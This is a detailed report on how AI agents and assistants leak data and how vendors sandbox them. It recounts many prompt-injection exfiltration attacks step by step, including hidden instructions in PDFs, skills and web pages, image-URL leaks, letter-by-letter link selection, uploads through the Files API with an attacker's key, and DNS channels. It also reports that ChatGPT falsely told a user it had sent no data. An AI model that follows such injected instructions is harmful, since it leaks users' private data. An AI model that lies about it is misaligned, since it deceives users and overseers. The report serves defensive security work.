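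Anthropic's launch post claimed that a successful prompt injection would be "fully isolated". The current documentation calls the sandbox a way to reduce risk, not a complete boundary, which seems more accurate.

### Codex and OpenShell

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex has no network access by default when it runs on a developer's own computer. Turning on network access and restricting it to certain domains are separate settings. *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026), a third-party guide, notes that the plain network setting has no domain filter, so a user who turns on only that setting gives Codex access to the whole internet.

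OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes an on/off setting for internet access in each Codex cloud environment. A user who turns access on can start from an empty allowlist, a preset list of sites that developers commonly use to download packages, or no restriction, and can also limit requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. *Running Codex safely* describes OpenAI's network policy for its own staff, which permits expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

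OpenShell denies outbound traffic by default, and each rule must name a program as well as a host and port. However, if an operator adds rules about methods and paths, the proxy by default only logs violations and still forwards the requests. The GitHub comment in the policy example would therefore go out until the operator switched the rules from "audit" to "enforce". NVIDIA recommends starting in audit mode to check that the rules fit the agent's normal traffic, which is sensible if the operator then switches to enforce mode.

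| | Network access at first | What the operator can restrict after opening it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, sandbox off (default) | Open to approved commands | Permission rules only |
| Claude Code, sandbox on | No hosts allowed, asks about new ones | Host and port |
| Codex on a local computer | Off | Host, and method in limited mode |
| Codex in the cloud | Depends on the environment's setting | Host and method |
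| OpenShell | Blocked, asks the operator about new hosts | Program, host, port, method and path |

How long an approval lasts also matters. In Claude Code, a simple "yes" to a new host normally lasts for the session, and in NVIDIA's OpenShell an approval lasts until the operator destroys the sandbox. NVIDIA's Red Team advises against both and recommends a fresh confirmation each time, because an attacker can later exploit access that a user granted for a legitimate purpose. This is safer in principle, but it brings back the constant prompts that sandboxes were supposed to reduce.

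### Why file and network isolation need each other

If a sandbox restricts files but not the network, the agent can send out anything it can read. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read almost the whole computer by default, including the files where developers keep cloud credentials and login keys. Unless the user blocks access to those files, the network restriction is the main thing keeping them private.

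If a sandbox restricts the network but not files, an agent can get around it by editing a file that the computer runs automatically. For example, a shell reads a startup script whenever the user opens a terminal. If the agent adds a command to this script, the command runs outside the sandbox, with full network access, the next time the user opens a terminal. An attacker can also redirect a tool's traffic to another server by changing the tool's settings.

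NVIDIA's Red Team lists three mandatory controls: restricting egress, blocking writes outside the project folder, and blocking writes to the agent's configuration files anywhere, including inside that folder. Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to its own settings and to Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. On Linux, though, Anthropic's separate runtime builds its list of protected files only at launch and doesn't cover repositories that the agent downloads later. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes Codex profiles that combine file and network rules in one named policy, which makes them easier to review together.

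A project's configuration files can be dangerous before the agent has done anything. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three reported flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to trust a project folder. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded someone else's repository to review it. At startup, Claude Code read the repository's settings file and ran a hook from it before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code ignore a project's settings until the user agrees to trust the folder.

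### What survives if the agent gains control inside

The strength of a sandbox depends on what still restricts an attacker who controls everything inside it. Anthropic uses a different design in each of three products.

Claude Code uses a process sandbox. The agent's commands run as ordinary processes on the user's computer, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces their restrictions. But the same kernel runs everything else on the machine, and an attacker who finds a flaw in it could escape the file and network restrictions together. Another weakness, which Anthropic points out, is that a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it, so an injected instruction or a careless approval may get a command run without restrictions.

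The chat service claude.ai runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers. A container gives a program its own view of the file system and network but normally shares the host's kernel. Anthropic adds gVisor, a layer that uses a separate process to handle the program's requests to the kernel. Each session has its own temporary files and no access to the user's computer. Someone who took over a container would find little of the user's data beyond that session, and would still have to get through gVisor to attack Anthropic's servers or other customers.

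Claude Cowork, which does general office work on the user's computer, runs code in a virtual machine with its own kernel. The virtual machine can access the user's chosen folder and a settings folder, but credentials stay outside it. Anthropic lists six isolation mechanisms. If the agent gained root access (full administrative control) inside the virtual machine, it could defeat four of them, but not the two enforced by software outside the virtual machine's kernel. To reach the rest of the computer, an attacker would need a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine.

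| Design | Data within reach of an attacker who controls the inside | What the attacker must still defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox (Claude Code) | The project folder and, by default, most readable files on the computer | The kernel that the whole computer uses |
| Container with gVisor (claude.ai) | One session's temporary files | gVisor, then the controls on Anthropic's servers |
| Virtual machine (Claude Cowork) | The folders the user has shared | The hypervisor |

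Anthropic gives Claude Code's blast radius as the local workspace. Under the default rules for reading files, it is larger than that.

NVIDIA's Red Team recommends full virtual machines where possible and regards gVisor as better than sharing a kernel, though potentially weaker than a virtual machine. It argues that the extra delay is often small compared with the time spent waiting for the model. Anthropic also considers who uses the product. A developer can usually judge whether a shell command is safe, but Cowork's typical user can't, so Cowork needs a boundary that doesn't depend on the user's judgement.

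A virtual machine still needs an egress policy. If it has unrestricted internet access, an injected instruction can make the agent send out every file in the shared folder without escaping the virtual machine. Anthropic found that the mature components, such as the hypervisor and gVisor, held up across its products, while the allowlist proxy it had built itself failed to stop data from leaving through an approved destination.

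### What the restrictions cost

Package installation is the most common problem, because a project may need hundreds of libraries and the agent can't download them with the network off. *Securing Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Codex's cloud version can install packages during a setup phase with internet access, before the agent starts work without it. This works well if the developer knows in advance what the project needs, but if the agent discovers halfway through that it needs another library, someone has to permit the package site or start again.

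Some tools don't work in the sandbox. Most database drivers ignore the proxy settings, so they can't connect even to a permitted host. Docker is incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox. On macOS, Git can't connect over SSH, and tools such as gh and Terraform may reject the certificates of the sites they contact.

Users can work around this by listing a command to run outside the sandbox, but the command then has the user's full access. Anthropic warns that a broad exception for Docker covers everything Docker can do. Even a narrow exception can be risky, because the agent may be able to edit the file that defines what Docker runs and then run it outside the sandbox. A developer who adds exceptions until the build works may end up with a sandbox that restricts very little.

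In Cowork's original design, the agent loop ran inside a virtual machine, so the whole product stopped working if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the loop outside so that Claude could help diagnose the fault, but the code Claude writes still runs inside. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers outside, partly because some of them need to work with other programs on the computer. It considers the loss of security from moving the loop minimal. However, the MCP servers are now like any other software the user installs, and administrators have to decide which to allow.

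Virtual machines also keep out a company's own security software. Many companies run endpoint detection and response tools, which monitor each computer for signs of an attack. These tools can detect that Cowork's virtual machine is running but can't inspect what happens inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. A company that needs live monitoring may therefore prefer a process sandbox, which provides weaker isolation but lets the company's security software monitor the commands run inside it.

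## How do chat and browsing assistants leak data, and how are those routes closed?

A sandbox restricts the programs an agent starts. A chat or browsing assistant may send data out without starting any, because other machines act on the text it writes. For example, a browser may load an image from an address the model wrote. A restriction works only if it applies to the machine that makes the request, so a builder has to know which machine that is.

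### Which machine makes the request

An assistant can leak private data by writing it into the address of an image in its answer, which is the route EchoLeak used. If the user's browser requests the image directly from the attacker's server, an egress proxy around the vendor's servers would not stop the leak.

A link works the same way, except that the user has to click it. Messaging apps can remove the need for a click, because apps such as Slack and Discord fetch addresses posted in a chat to show a title and preview image (Willison, 2024, *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*). The security company PromptArmor notes that data can therefore leak as soon as an agent replies in such an app. A program that posts to Slack can turn off previews for its own messages.

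When the assistant opens a page itself, the request usually comes from the vendor's servers, so a company can't block it with its own firewall and depends on the vendor's restrictions. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) describes an attack on ChatGPT with access to a Gmail account and the web, using a vulnerability that has since been fixed. According to SecurityWeek, the attack left no clear traces because neither the request nor the data passed through the user's ChatGPT client.

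A search query goes to a search provider, whose records an attacker normally can't read. The danger is greater if the search tool also opens web addresses. Even a message to a trusted person can leak data if it contains an image that their mail program loads.

| Route | Machine that makes the request | Trigger | Where the restriction must sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image in an answer | The user's browser or app | The answer appears | The chat interface |
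| Link in an answer | The user's browser | The user clicks | The chat interface |
| Link preview | The messaging service or app | The message arrives | The preview settings |
| Page fetch | Usually the vendor's server | The model calls the tool | The fetch tool |
| Search query | Usually the vendor's server | The model calls the tool | The search tool |
| Image in a message | The recipient's mail or chat program | The recipient opens the message | The sending tool or the recipient's program |

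### Notion's search tool

In September 2025, Notion added AI agents to its workspace app, which companies use for notes and databases. A day later, Abi Raghuram of the security company CodeIntegrity showed how a PDF could make an agent send out a company's client list. The PDF contained instructions in white text on a white background. When a user asked for a summary, the agent read the instructions, collected the clients' names and revenue figures, and put them in a web address that the text said belonged to an internal system.

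The agent then passed the address to its search tool, which accepted addresses as well as search terms, so the data reached the attacker's server. Willison suggested that Notion stop the tool from accepting addresses, which would have closed this route whatever the PDF contained and still let users search the web.

Notion's response was broader. According to The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025), Notion improved its detection of injected text, began asking users to approve any suspicious or model-generated link before an agent opens it, and let administrators turn off web access. Turning off web access is the strongest of these measures because it doesn't depend on recognizing an attack. Asking about every model-generated link could also be reliable, since code can check whether an address appeared before the model wrote it. But deciding whether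 a link looks suspicious takes judgement, and the user may approve the link anyway.

Notion now also lets administrators restrict which addresses agents can access. It acknowledges that no system protects perfectly against these attacks and recommends larger models for work that combines sensitive data with outside content. The CodeIntegrity demonstration used Claude Sonnet 4, which was not a small model, so choosing a larger model can't replace the restrictions.

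### Copilot Cowork's messages to its own user

Microsoft Copilot Cowork is an agent that works across a user's Microsoft 365 account with that user's permissions. According to Microsoft's documentation, it asks for approval before sensitive actions such as sending an email or posting in Teams. But PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which Willison reported in May 2026, found that Cowork sends messages to its own user without asking, and that the user can't change this.

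The exception can leak data, even though the user is entitled to see their own data, because Outlook and Teams load outside images when the user opens a message. Cowork can also obtain pre-authenticated download links, which let anyone who has them download a file without logging in.

PromptArmor combined these features in a demonstration. The user uploaded a skill (a file of instructions for a particular kind of task) that they had found online. Five of its 81 lines were malicious. When the user asked for a review of the week's work, Cowork followed those lines, obtained download links for recent files, and put the links into image addresses in a Teams message to the user. When the user opened Teams, the app requested the images, which sent the links to the attacker, who could then download the files.

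The attack worked in all five trials of one injection, which shows that the route was open but can't establish a general success rate. Choosing Claude Opus 4.7 explicitly, instead of letting Cowork pick between it and a smaller model, led to a more thorough search and more leaked documents. The user could see a record of the agent's actions, but not the malicious content of the message. A scheduled task could repeat the leak without anyone watching.

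PromptArmor described the attack as a design risk, not a specific bug, and does not report a fix from Microsoft. It had separately told Microsoft about a flaw in Cowork's sandbox, which its report *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* describes in the past tense. That flaw did not involve messages, so fixing it would not close this route.

PromptArmor advises administrators to reduce what each user can access and to block downloads of sensitive SharePoint files. The download block stops Cowork from obtaining the links, but it also stops people from printing or syncing those files, or opening them in Word or Excel. Removing outside images from every message the agent writes should disrupt users' work much less. An approval prompt would help only if the user could see the image addresses in the draft.

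The support assistant has the same weakness, even if it can reply only to the address on the customer's account. A planted web page could get it to include an image whose URL contains the customer's record, and the customer's mail program would then send that record to the attacker when it loaded the image. The harness should therefore remove images and unapproved links before it sends anything.

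### Keeping images from loading

The usual defence in a web interface is a content security policy. The server sends this policy with the page, and it lists the domains from which the browser may load images. When the model writes an image address, the browser applies a deterministic check, comparing the domain with the list and making no request if the domain is missing.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported the image route to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, and Microsoft added a content security policy to Bing Chat that May, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. OpenAI added a check on image addresses in December, but not to its macOS and iOS apps. A browser policy doesn't automatically protect other programs that display the same answer, so each one needs its own restriction.

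A content security policy also allows everything on an approved domain, and EchoLeak bypassed one through an approved Microsoft service that fetched outside addresses. A rule that restricts image loading doesn't cover links that the user clicks.

Some products load images through a proxy, a vendor server that requests each image and passes it to the browser. This hides the user's IP address, but by itself it doesn't protect data in the image's URL, because the attacker's server still receives that URL from the proxy. The proxy has to check the whole URL before requesting the image. Blocking all external images is simpler and more reliable, though users lose some useful images.

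### Reading from a cache

With cached browsing, the assistant reads a copy of a page that the vendor stored earlier. If the model requests a URL containing stolen data, the lookup fails because the cache has no such page. The attacker doesn't receive the data because no request reaches their server.

This works only if the system never contacts the live site for a missing page. Many caches do contact it, because they are built for speed. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, an earlier edition of the documentation for Claude's page-fetching tool, describes such a cache, which improves performance but doesn't prevent exfiltration. A cache used as a security control has to refuse requests for pages it doesn't already hold, so the assistant can't read new pages and may give outdated answers.

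### Checking where an address came from

Most assistants need live web pages, so some vendors check where a URL came from. They aim to let the model open an existing URL but not construct one with data in it.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why a list of reputable domains wasn't enough. Many reputable sites have redirects, which can forward a request to an attacker's server after the first domain has passed the check. A strict list would also produce so many warnings that users might learn to click through them.

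OpenAI checks the exact address instead. Its crawler, a program that explores the public web, builds an index without access to anyone's conversations. Before an agent automatically loads a page or image, software looks for its address in the index. If the address is there, the agent may load it. Otherwise, the system either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

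OpenAI reasons that an address already public before the conversation is unlikely to contain that user's private data. It calls the mechanism Safe Url and also uses it for page visits in its Atlas browser and searches in Deep Research, its research agent. OpenAI claims only that Safe Url prevents quiet leaks through the address itself. A page that passes the check can still contain false information or malicious instructions.

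Anthropic checks addresses against the conversation instead of a public index. When its web_fetch tool launched, Claude could fetch an address only if the user had provided it or it had appeared in earlier results from searches, fetches or tools run by the developer's own software (Willison, 2025, *Claude API*). If an injected instruction told Claude to add the user's recent answers to an attacker's address, the tool would not open the resulting address.

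### The web_fetch flaw

In July 2026, Ayush Paul published a way around this rule. Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, explains that web_fetch could follow links inside pages it had already fetched. An attacker could therefore supply the links, and the ones Claude chose to follow would reveal the data.

Paul built a website for a fictional coffee shop. When Claude visited, the site claimed that AI assistants had to identify their users by browsing an alphabetical directory one letter at a time. Claude had private information about the user in its memory of past conversations. It chose the link for the first letter of the user's name, received a page with links for the next letter, and continued. The site showed these instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person checking it would have seen nothing unusual.

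Paul extracted the user's name, home city and employer. Claude never constructed an address, so every request satisfied the rule.

Anthropic said it had already found the flaw internally, and paid no bounty. It fixed the problem by stopping web_fetch from following links in pages it had fetched, so Claude could open only addresses from the user or its search tool. This also limits Claude's usefulness for research, which normally involves following links from one page to another.

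Developers who use web_fetch through Anthropic's API can't assume they have this restriction. The Chinese edition of the current documentation, *Web fetch 工具*, still lists earlier fetch results as a permitted source of URLs by default, though developers can exclude them with the `url_sources` setting.

The same setting matters for results from the developer's own tools. The interface accepts addresses in these results by default, even if the tool only repeated text that Claude wrote. Claude could therefore construct an address, run a command that prints it, and then fetch it, which would defeat the rule. Developers can exclude a particular tool or all such tools. The interface also refuses addresses that appear to contain a password or key, unless that credential was in the developer's instructions or the user's message. This helps protect recognizable credentials, but not other data, such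 as a name split into single letters.

### How much a choice of link reveals

If an attacker offers 26 links, one for each letter, and can see which one the assistant opens, the choice carries at most:

log₂(26) ≈ 4.7 bits

A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. A sequence of k choices from N links, made in a known order, carries at most k × log₂(N) bits. Eight choices from 26 links can carry about 37.6 bits, enough to spell any eight-letter name.

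Leaking data by choosing among existing links is far slower than constructing an address. If the model could choose 200 characters of an address from a set of 64, a single request would carry 200 × 6 = 1,200 bits. Sending the same amount by choosing one of 26 links at a time would take 256 requests. A rule that bans constructed addresses therefore makes it much harder to steal a long document, but does little to protect a name or a short code.

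The attacker can also leak more per request by offering more links. Leaking a random 16-digit number, which contains about 53 bits, takes 12 requests with 26 links but only five with 4,096. A cap on requests has to be very low to protect short secrets, because even five requests with 26 links can distinguish almost 12 million possibilities. Anthropic's interface lets developers set a cap, but has none by default.

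The same method had already worked against ChatGPT. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a period when ChatGPT would open only the exact addresses it was given. Radware supplied a separate address for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT opened them in the order that spelled out the data. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* explains that an attacker could preserve the order of the characters by preparing a separate set of addresses for each position. Radware reported the problem in September 2025, and OpenAI released a fix on 16 December, according to BeyondMachines.

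OpenAI's public index makes this harder because the crawler has to find the attacker's pages before the attack. But the owner of an ordinary blog may already have 36 pages in the index, enough for one per letter and digit. OpenAI acknowledges this weakness in its technical paper on the index, according to Embrace The Red. Rehberger suggests caching responses for a few minutes or preventing an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session. An attacker could then no longer reuse one link for a repeated letter, but could still use a separate set of links for each position if enough were indexed.

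The remaining leak depends on how many attacker-controlled addresses the assistant can choose from. If the assistant can open only one address, which the user typed, and can open it only once, then whether it does so reveals at most one bit, provided the timing reveals nothing. Search results give it more choices, so an attacker with several pages in the results could probably still learn something. A cache that never contacts the live web removes this route.

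### What Lockdown Mode changes

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode combines several of these restrictions in one optional ChatGPT setting. It is meant to stop data from leaving after an injection has succeeded. The mode turns some features off entirely because OpenAI can't give strong deterministic guarantees about them. OpenAI announced it for organizations in February 2026 in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* and began offering it to personal accounts in June.

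OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page, lists the main changes:

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Cached pages only, so results may be old or missing |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers or retrieve them from the web. Users can still upload and generate images. |
| Deep Research and Agent Mode | Off |
| Canvas, ChatGPT's workspace for documents and code | Users can't give its code network access |
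| File downloads for analysis | Off, but ChatGPT can analyse files that the user uploads |

On personal accounts and self-managed ChatGPT Business accounts, Lockdown Mode also blocks live access to outside services and app actions that write data when these conflict with its protections. At the June launch, Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reported that these accounts could still use connectors whose data OpenAI had already copied to its own servers. Searching such a copy doesn't send a live request to the outside service. Users can turn the mode off for a single chat.

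In a managed workspace, such as a large company's, an administrator creates a Lockdown Mode role and assigns people to it. The mode doesn't automatically disable every app, because some work depends on them. The administrator chooses which apps and actions remain available, and a restriction in the Lockdown Mode role applies even if another role grants the access it blocks. This is more flexible, but an administrator's mistake can leave a route open.

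OpenAI sorts the actions of connected apps into two tiers of risk:

| Tier | App actions |
|---|---|
| High, not recommended | Any action in an untrusted app, and write actions in a trusted app if an attacker might be able to see the result |
| Medium, use with caution | Searches of administrator-managed indexes, read actions in trusted apps, and write actions in trusted apps if only trusted people can see the result |

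OpenAI does not call any action low-risk. A read action is less likely to send data out than a write action, but it can supply the sensitive data that another action sends. It can also be hard to judge who will see the result of an action. In Copilot Cowork, a message to the user's own inbox looks like a write action that reaches only a trusted recipient, but if the message loads an outside image, the attacker also receives data. An administrator therefore has to consider how other programs will display what the agent writes.

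Lockdown Mode doesn't affect memory, file uploads, conversation sharing or whether OpenAI may use conversations for training. It also doesn't change network access in Codex, so someone who turns it on in ChatGPT has to restrict Codex separately.

OpenAI says the mode substantially reduces the risk of data theft but isn't guaranteed to prevent it. Data could still leave through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features, or undiscovered techniques. An instruction hidden in a cached page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong.

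### Whether it should be the default

The case for making Lockdown Mode optional is that most people would lose more than they gained from it. Someone comparing train times needs current pages, and may have little in the conversation worth stealing. OpenAI designed the mode for people such as executives and security teams at prominent organizations, and says most users don't need it. The company's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, argued that the loss of functionality is worthwhile for people whose identity, work or data puts them at higher risk.

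For everyone else, OpenAI labels certain network features "Elevated Risk" and lets users decide whether to use them. This respects users' preferences but relies on them to judge the risk. A user may not know that a web page in one chat could expose information from a connected mailbox.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, praised the mode for restricting egress with deterministic rules instead of another AI system. But he inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a sufficiently determined attacker. That seems right, especially since OpenAI says the labelled features have risks that current safeguards don't fully address.

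*The Framing Gap* (2026) tested injected instructions to leak secrets and recorded no leaks in 48 valid trials of the ChatGPT product, although attacks on the model through OpenAI's API succeeded up to 100% of the time. The researchers couldn't see which of the product's protections made the difference. If the trials were independent, zero leaks in 48 would still be consistent with a true leak rate of about 6%, and an attacker who adapted to the product might do better. The result suggests that the product adds protection, but not enough for someone whose documents an attacker would try repeatedly to steal.

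## How can data leave through a permitted destination?

An egress proxy checks each request's destination against an allowlist. It usually doesn't check what the request contains or who can read it at the other end. Many services put all their customers on one domain and let them upload files or post messages. If the allowlist includes such a service, an attacker with an account there can use it to receive stolen data.

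### The upload from Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can connect to only a few domains. One of them is api.anthropic.com, which programs use to run Claude, and Anthropic says Cowork can't function without it. The same domain offers the Files API, which stores each uploaded file in the Anthropic account identified by the secret key sent with the upload.

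PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how an attacker could exploit this, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview. Willison (2026) reported the attack under the same title on 14 January. In the demonstration, a user connected a folder of confidential property documents and uploaded a Word file from the internet that posed as a skill for analysing real estate. The file contained instructions in tiny white text, along with the key to the attacker's own Anthropic account.

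When the user asked for an analysis, Claude followed the instructions and used the attacker's key to upload a loan estimate containing financial figures and partial social security numbers. The document appeared in the attacker's account, where the attacker could ask Claude questions about it. Cowork never asked the user to approve anything.

The egress proxy approved the upload because it checked only the destination:

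| Part of the request | Value | Did the proxy check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | api.anthropic.com | Yes, and it was on the allowlist |
| Function | Upload a file | No |
| Account key | The attacker's | No |
| Content | The user's loan estimate | No |

The proxy's approval followed its rule, which permitted any request to that domain. The attack did not break out of the virtual machine. The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, a small model. PromptArmor also got Claude Opus 4.5 to leak customer records by the same route, although that model resists injections better.

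Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* had described this route in October 2025, in the tool that claude.ai uses to run code. Despite its name, the tool's default network setting, "Package managers only", also allowed access to Anthropic's API. Johann Rehberger used a malicious document to make Claude save the user's last conversation to a file and upload it to Rehberger's own account through the Files API, which accepted up to 30 MB per file.

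Anthropic closed Rehberger's report within an hour, calling the problem a model safety issue and therefore out of scope. Five days later it said this was a mistake. Calling the problem a model safety issue suggests fixing the model, whereas Rehberger wanted the sandbox to let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Apostol (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, reported on 16 January that Anthropic was updating Cowork's virtual machine.

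### Why the new check runs inside the virtual machine

The fix Anthropic described in May 2026 is close to Rehberger's proposal. A second proxy, inside the virtual machine, intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API and forwards only requests that carry that machine's own session token. It rejects a request with the attacker's key, regardless of what file the request contains or how the attacker worded the instructions.

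The proxy also blocks headers (extra fields in a request) that would make Anthropic's servers fetch an outside address. Without this block, a request with the right token might still send data out through those servers, much as EchoLeak did through a Microsoft Teams service.

Anthropic couldn't make this check on its servers, where the malicious upload looked like a customer storing a file in their own account. The key was valid, and the file went to the account that the key belonged to. Cowork's requests look the same as any other program's, so Anthropic had no way to tell from its servers that this one came from somebody else's session. The proxy inside the virtual machine handles only that session's requests, so it can treat any key other than the session's own as foreign.

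This reasoning rules out the servers, but it doesn't obviously rule out a proxy on the user's computer, just outside the virtual machine, which could also compare tokens. A proxy there might be safer, because code that gained full control of the virtual machine could perhaps disable a proxy inside it.

### An allowlist grants capabilities

Anthropic now suggests thinking of each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", rather than as a filter on destinations as it had before, because permitting a domain gives the agent every function reachable there. That is much more access than most tasks need. Hardy's remedy for the Tymshare compiler was also a capability, but it would have authorised writing to only one file.

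A builder who takes this view has to ask what else the agent could do at each domain, and who could read the result. For a coding agent, the answers might be:

| Permitted service | What the task needs | What else the entry permits | Who could learn something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | Running the model | Uploading files | The owner of the account whose key is in the request |
| GitHub's API | Reading a project's issues | Posting comments | Anyone, if the project is public |
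| Python's package index | Downloading known packages | Downloading an obscure package that the attacker published | The attacker, from public download statistics |

### An expired domain and a request logger

In Cowork's case, the permitted domain belonged on the list. Salesforce and Google had entries that didn't.

ForcedLeak was a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents that work with customer records. An attacker could put instructions in a sales enquiry sent through Web-to-Lead, a form on a company's website. When an employee later asked the agent about the enquiry, the agent would collect other potential customers' email addresses and put them in an image URL.

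Salesforce's content security policy should have blocked the image, but it still allowed a domain whose registration had expired, and researchers at Noma Security had registered that domain (Willison, 2025). The browser compared domain names, so it couldn't detect that the domain had a new owner.

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce deployed a fix on 8 September, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that the flaw became public on 25 September, with a severity score of 9.4. Salesforce secured the expired domain again and began enforcing an allowlist of trusted URLs on its agents' output (The Hacker News, 2025). Securing the domain closed the route Noma had used, but the new allowlist could fail in the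 same way if Salesforce let another listed domain expire.

The default browser allowlist in Google's code editor Antigravity included webhook.site, according to PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*. Anyone can create an address on that site and read the requests sent to it. Such services are useful for testing software, but they also let an attacker receive stolen data without getting their own server onto the allowlist.

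PromptArmor hid instructions in a web page disguised as a programming guide. When a developer asked Antigravity to follow the guide, Google's Gemini model collected code and cloud credentials, put them in a webhook.site URL, and had the browser open it. The credentials were in a file that Git was set to ignore. By default, Antigravity's file-reading tool can't open such files, so Gemini read the file with a shell command.

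Google's response was weaker than Salesforce's. Antigravity warned new users about data theft, and *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* (Willison, 2025) notes that Google listed exfiltration through the browser agent as a known issue it was working to fix. It isn't clear that Google has removed webhook.site from the default list. Agentpedia, an unofficial guide and not a strong source, describes it as still listed in an update about a March 2026 report. Removing it would leave other routes open. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* lists leaks through Antigravity's page-reading tool and through images.

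Antigravity also has a denylist of dangerous addresses that overrides the allowlist, according to Google's *Allowlist / Denylist*. The denylist helps against known malicious sites, but webhook.site is a legitimate service. If the browser tries to open an unlisted address, the user gets an "always allow" button that adds it to the allowlist. Adding addresses this way will probably leave more entries on the list that nobody has examined.

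### Services that accept free text

A developer can usually do without webhook.site but still needs some services that accept text from users. Issue trackers, shared documents, chat services and cloud storage are all meant to show what one person writes to others. If an agent puts a password in a bug report, the issue tracker stores the report like any other.

An attacker can sometimes get data out without supplying a key, by injecting an instruction that tells the agent to post the data publicly from the user's own account. The token check that fixed Cowork would approve this request because it comes from the user's account.

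Permitting only GET requests blocks most attempts to post data, but some web forms accept answers in the URL. An attacker who owns such a form on a permitted domain could get the agent to fill it in by having it open a link.

### Name lookups

Name lookups can leak data even if a firewall blocks every connection that would follow. The program sends its lookup to a resolver, a server that looks names up. If the resolver doesn't already have the answer, it sends the name to the domain's own name server, where an attacker who owns the domain can read any data contained in the name.

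OpenAI had blocked ordinary internet connections from the environment where ChatGPT runs Python, but DNS lookups still worked. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) used these lookups to send data out of a custom version of ChatGPT that posed as a doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results and described their symptoms. ChatGPT gave an assessment and also sent it, with the patient's name, to the researchers' server. When the user asked whether it had sent the data anywhere, ChatGPT replied that it had not.

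Lookups carry data out slowly, but they can still carry a short summary, which may be the most valuable part of a conversation. The answers can also carry data back in, and the researchers used them to send commands to the environment and run them there. OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the problem itself, and OpenAI finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) had the same weakness in Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter, a service that runs code for agents. Its sandbox mode could connect to Amazon's S3 storage service, and AWS had left name lookups on to make those connections work. According to BeyondTrust (2026), AWS had advertised the mode as "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust reported the leak in September 2025. AWS deployed a fix in November, withdrew it, and decided in December to change the documentation instead. It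 closed the route in April 2026, a month after BeyondTrust published its findings.

AWS had recommended a different mode, in which customers configure their own private network. But according to a test on haitmg.pl, that mode still leaked data through DNS lookups on 26 April unless the customer had also set up a DNS firewall, which filters name lookups. It is more reliable to look up only names that have already passed the allowlist, as Claude Code's proxy does.

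### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) examined how a customer could confine a borrowed program so that it couldn't pass the customer's private data to the program's owner. With an agent, the data would go to an attacker instead of the program's owner.

Lampson divided possible leaks into three kinds. Storage channels are places, such as a file, where the program can write data for its owner to read later. Legitimate channels carry information that the owner is supposed to get. His example was the bill for using the program, because the program could encode data in the amount. Covert channels were not meant to carry information at all. For example, a program can vary how heavily it uses the computer, and another program can detect the resulting changes in speed.

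Total isolation would prevent these leaks, but Lampson called it "quite impractical" because even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak data. He therefore let a confined program call another program if that program was also confined, or if the customer trusted it not to leak the data or help anyone else do so. Anthropic's Files API didn't meet this condition in Cowork because it would store a file for the owner of whatever key came with the request.

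Lampson's rule for legitimate and covert channels was that the customer must determine everything the program puts into them. A customer can do this for a bill by calculating the price in advance. But someone who could determine all of an agent's messages in advance wouldn't need the agent, so the model has to make some of the choices. An attacker can learn from any of those choices they can observe.

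For example, an injected instruction could leak data through the package index in the coding policy by telling the agent to download an obscure package only if the company is about to be sold. The package's owner could then look for the download in the public statistics. Other people's downloads might obscure the signal, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable encoding can get information through a noisy channel if the program has any effect on it, however small. To prevent all leakage, a builder would have to make everything the attacker can observe independent of the private data, which isn't possible while the model influences any communication that the attacker can observe.

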